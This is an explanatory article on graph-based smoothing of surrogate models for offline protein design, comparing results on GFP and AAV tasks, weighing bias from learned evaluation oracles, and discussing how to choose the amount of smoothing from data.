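With $\gamma = 1$, two connected sequences with labels 1 and 0 get new labels of 2/3 and 1/3. If a sequence with label 1 has ten neighbours with label 0, each connected only to it, its label falls to 0.17 and theirs rise to 0.08. The average label never changes, so the method moves score from isolated peaks to the sequences around them. This can turn a flat region around a peak into a slope that leads toward it.

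The search uses Gibbs With Gradients, a sampling method for discrete inputs. It uses one input gradient to estimate how every possible substitution would change the prediction. It then draws a substitution at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and accepts or rejects it based on the actual change in the prediction and the chance of proposing the reverse move. The gradient estimates are poor if the surrogate is rough, so Kirjner and colleagues expected smoothing to help. After each of 15 rounds, the search groups similar sequences and keeps the one with the highest prediction in each group.

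### Results on two proteins

Kirjner and colleagues built tasks from measurements of about 56,000 variants of GFP, a protein of 237 amino acids, and 44,156 variants of a 28-amino-acid segment of the shell of a virus, AAV. An earlier GFP task was too easy because its training data included the natural protein, which is among the best sequences. The new tasks use training sequences that score between the 20th and 40th percentiles (medium) or below the 30th (hard), and that are at least six or seven mutations away from every sequence in the top 1%.

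The evaluation oracle is a neural network trained on all the measurements. The table gives the oracle's median score for the 128 proposed designs, scaled so that the lowest measurement is 0 and the highest is 1. *A Variational Perspective on Generative Protein Fitness Optimization* (Bogensperger, Narnhofer and colleagues, 2025) reuses these tasks and reports the range of the training scores.

| | GFP medium | GFP hard | AAV medium | AAV hard |
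|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2,828 | 2,426 | 2,139 | 3,448 |
| Median training score | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Highest training score | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Same search without smoothing | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GGS | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

On all four tasks, the median GGS design beat the best training sequence, according to the oracle. The gain was largest on GFP hard, where no training sequence scored above 0.10.

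Kirjner and colleagues also gave the smoothed surrogate to six other optimizers. The next table shows each one's median score without and with smoothing.

| Optimizer | GFP medium | GFP hard | AAV medium | AAV hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 0.14 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| AdaLead | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| GFlowNets | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
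| Bayesian optimization | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.22 |
| Proximal exploration | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

Smoothing raised the score in 10 of the 24 comparisons, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 8. The large gains were with CbAS, which repeatedly fits a generative model to promising sequences, and AdaLead, a greedy search by mutation and recombination. Neither follows the surrogate's gradient, so better gradients cannot be the only benefit. But smoothing did little or nothing for the other four optimizers, so it is not a general remedy for a weak optimizer.

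### Accuracy or easier search?

Smoothing could help by making the surrogate more accurate or easier to search. Kirjner and colleagues partly separated these effects in a further experiment. They compared the surrogate's predictions with laboratory measurements, both in its training data and held out, and recorded how often the search accepted a proposed mutation. Errors are in each protein's own units. The "hardest" AAV task has only 476 training sequences, all with scores in the lowest tenth and at least 13 mutations away from the best sequences.

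| Task | Training error | Held-out error | Proposals accepted | Median design score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP medium | 0.10 → 0.20 | 1.29 → 0.88 | 61% → 62% | 0.51 → 0.76 |
| GFP hard | 0.06 → 0.15 | 1.44 → 0.93 | 1% → 43% | 0.10 → 0.74 |
| AAV hard | 0.48 → 0.55 | 3.70 → 3.09 | 30% → 78% | 0.33 → 0.60 |
| AAV hardest | 0.47 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 4.59 | 1% → 64% | 0.25 → 0.38 |

On GFP medium, smoothing hardly changed the acceptance rate but cut the held-out error by a third, so the designs probably improved because the surrogate was more accurate. On the hardest AAV task, smoothing did not make the surrogate more accurate, but the search accepted far more mutations and the designs improved. On the other two tasks, the surrogate was more accurate and the search also accepted more mutations. On the hardest GFP task, which had 397 training sequences, smoothing left the median score at zero.

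The size of the benefit is uncertain even when measured by the oracle's scores. For GFP medium, the unsmoothed search scores 0.10 in the main comparison and 0.51 in this one, so the gain from smoothing is 0.66 or 0.25, depending on the comparison.

Bogensperger and colleagues provide a useful check because they ran a different search on the same smoothed and unsmoothed surrogates, with the same oracle. Their method, VLGPO, learns a continuous code for sequences and a generative model of those codes, then steers the generator toward high surrogate predictions.

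| Surrogate used by VLGPO | GFP medium | GFP hard | AAV medium | AAV hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Smoothed | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Smoothing slightly lowered VLGPO's scores on the medium tasks and raised them on the hard ones. On GFP hard, it added only 0.03, compared with 0.74 in the main GGS comparison. The unsmoothed surrogate was therefore already informative enough to find high-scoring sequences, and much of GGS's gain on GFP probably came from overcoming a weakness of its own search. However, VLGPO has some smoothing even with the unsmoothed surrogate. Bogensperger and colleagues argue that its generative model regularizes the gradients and makes extra smoothing unnecessary. The smoothed surrogate also made the designs more alike. On GFP medium, the median number of mutations between two designs fell from 4.3 to 2.1.

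### Bias from a smooth evaluation oracle

A less favourable explanation is that smooth surrogates score well because the oracle is itself a smooth model. In the example of the narrow peak and the broad hill, suppose the oracle has learned the true objective averaged with $s = 0.3$. An accurate surrogate leads the search to the peak, where the true score is 2 but the oracle's score is 0.63. A smoothed surrogate leads it to the hill, where the true score is 1 and the oracle's score is 0.96. The benchmark would then rank smoothing first, even though it found the worse design.

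The set-up of the GGS tasks makes this a serious possibility. The surrogate and the oracle are networks of the same architecture, with about 157,000 weights, and differ only in their training data and labels. They may therefore share errors, such as missing an interaction between distant positions. Kirjner and colleagues chose this architecture for the oracle because it was more accurate than the transformer used in earlier work. They acknowledge that a learned oracle can be unreliable, and they did not test their designed sequences in the laboratory.

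Work on other oracles shows how much such scores can depend on the model. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) scored designs from 12 methods with several oracles. When one GFP oracle was retrained with five random seeds, three different methods ranked first. Bayesian optimization ranked second with one kind of network but last with two others. In a task with 50-base DNA sequences, an oracle predicted scores of 0.78 and 0.86 for sequences made of a single repeated base, although the highest measured score was 0.73. Surana and colleagues did not test the GGS oracle or compare smoothed with unsmoothed surrogates, so their results show that learned oracles are unreliable but not that they favour smoothing.

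The GGS oracle can also predict scores higher than any in its data. Nie and colleagues used it to evaluate their method, StructEvo, whose GFP medium designs scored 1.11 on average, on a scale where 1 is the highest measurement. These designs may be real improvements, or the oracle's predictions may be wrong. StructEvo's scores are also not directly comparable with GGS's, because StructEvo could query the oracle for 128 sequences in each of 15 rounds.

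Two results suggest that oracle bias is not the whole explanation. First, smoothing reduced held-out error on the main GFP and AAV tasks, and that error is calculated from laboratory measurements. Second, an oracle that simply favoured smoothed surrogates should have favoured them in VLGPO's results too, but the unsmoothed surrogate did better on both medium tasks. Smoothing therefore seems to bring real benefits for some searches. Neither result shows how much brighter the GGS designs would be in a laboratory.

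### Tasks with complete measurements

A complete table of measurements removes the oracle's bias, though not the measurement noise. TF Bind 8 has such a table, covering all 65,536 DNA sequences of eight bases, and the results there are less favourable to smoothing. In the reruns described earlier, RoMA and the Gaussian process both scored well below gradient ascent on an ordinary network, although RoMA's encoding of sequences may explain part of its low score.

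TF Bind 8 differs from the GFP tasks in its oracle and in how much of the sequence space its offline data cover. The TF Bind 8 data contain about half of all possible sequences, so few false peaks can form and smoothing has little to correct. GFP has $20^{237}$ possible sequences, and the hard task supplies 2,426. The difference in results could come from the oracle, the amount of data or the ruggedness of the objectives.

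Surana and colleagues used the same table to measure a learned oracle's errors. They trained the oracle on 1% of the sequences and compared its predictions with the rest of the table. The errors were large for the lowest and highest scores, which include the designs a search looks for.

The same approach could test GGS. A designer could train on low-scoring variants of GB1 or PhoQ, run the search on smoothed and unsmoothed surrogates, and look up the true scores. But only four positions vary in these datasets, so the test would not cover the long series of mutations that GFP requires. Kim and colleagues describe Ehrlich functions, artificial objectives for sequences that include epistasis and rule out some sequences. These functions give exact scores at any sequence length, so a designer could use them to measure how the benefit of smoothing changes as the objective becomes more rugged.

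### Choosing the amount of smoothing from data

To choose a slope cap, a designer can start with the slopes between pairs of data points:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{\|x_i - x_j\|}.$$

If the measurements are exact, the true objective's Lipschitz constant is at least the largest of these slopes. A surrogate whose Lipschitz constant is capped below that value cannot fit the data exactly, and the forced-error bound gives the minimum error for each pair. The median slope would be far too low as a cap, because half of the observed slopes exceed it. Tan and colleagues use the median to space out embeddings, not to limit the surrogate.

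Measurement noise inflates the observed slopes, especially for close pairs. If each score has an error with standard deviation 0.05, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.07. For designs 0.01 apart, that gives a typical slope of 7 even if the true objective is flat. The largest observed slope then probably reflects noise between two close designs. In the GFP data, repeated measurements of the natural protein differ enough to put it both in the 50th to 60th percentile and among the top sequences, and two different scores for the same sequence give an infinite slope.

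If no measurement is wrong by more than $\nu$, a safe lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant is

$$L \ge \max_{i,j} \frac{|y_i - y_j| - 2\nu}{\|x_i - x_j\|}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, a difference of 0.12 at a distance of 0.01 implies a slope of at least 2 instead of 12. If the noise has no fixed limit, the designer can estimate its variance $\sigma^2$ from repeated measurements, then subtract $2\sigma^2$ from the average squared difference between pairs at a given distance. The square root of the remainder, divided by the distance, is the typical true slope at that scale. Because it is an average, rare cliffs will barely affect it.

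Sparse data cause the opposite error because they can miss cliffs entirely. TF Bind 8 has 786,432 pairs of neighbouring sequences. A random 1% of the sequences contains only about 79 of these pairs, so it would almost certainly miss a cliff that affects only a few pairs. Offline data also tend to lack high-scoring designs, and therefore the slopes that lead up to the best ones.

Observed slopes can be misleading, as in the GFP hard task. All its training scores lie between 0 and 0.10, and two different sequences are at least $\sqrt2$ apart in the one-hot code, so no observed slope can exceed 0.07. If the designer caps the surrogate's slope at 0.07 and the surrogate fits the data exactly, its prediction can be at most 0.36 at seven substitutions from the best training sequence, a distance of $\sqrt{14}$. The surrogate therefore could not predict a score close to 1 there, although the top sequences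 may be only seven mutations from the data.

Measures of ruggedness that average over the whole landscape are more stable, but they also change with the sample. Huang and colleagues tested this on an NK landscape with 15 positions and $k = 7$, where the rate of reciprocal sign epistasis was 0.189. Adding noise equal to a fifth of the scores' standard deviation raised the rate to 0.198. Removing half of the sequences lowered it to 0.177, so the landscape looked slightly smoother. But the removal also lowered autocorrelation, which measures how similar the scores of nearby sequences are, from 0.115 to 0.055, and by that measure the landscape looked considerably more rugged.

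For graph smoothing, a statistical interpretation of $\gamma$ can help us choose it. Suppose the errors in the labels are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and we treat the true differences along the graph's connections as independent and normal with variance $\tau^2$. The smoothed labels are then the most probable true scores if $\gamma = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so $\gamma$ should be larger when the labels are noisier and smaller when the objective is more rugged. In GGS, however, most of the labels are a network's predictions, so $\sigma^2$ must also include the network's errors, which repeated measurements do not reveal.

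Kirjner and colleagues chose $\gamma = 1$ by trying several values, and they call the choice of $\gamma$ the biggest limitation of their method. A value of 10 made the AAV designs worse but had little effect on the GFP designs. Training error doesn't help in choosing $\gamma$, because smoothing raised it on nearly every task, including those where smoothing helped most.

A better test is to withhold the highest-scoring designs in the offline data, train surrogates with different amounts of smoothing on the rest, and compare how well each ranks the withheld designs among the others. This imitates the real task of finding designs better than any in the training data. Withholding designs at random would mostly test predictions between known points, where a rougher surrogate may do well. Even when the best designs are withheld, the test cannot detect a cliff or narrow peak beyond the best measured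 design, so the choice of how much to smooth still depends on what the designer knows about the chemistry or physics of the problem.
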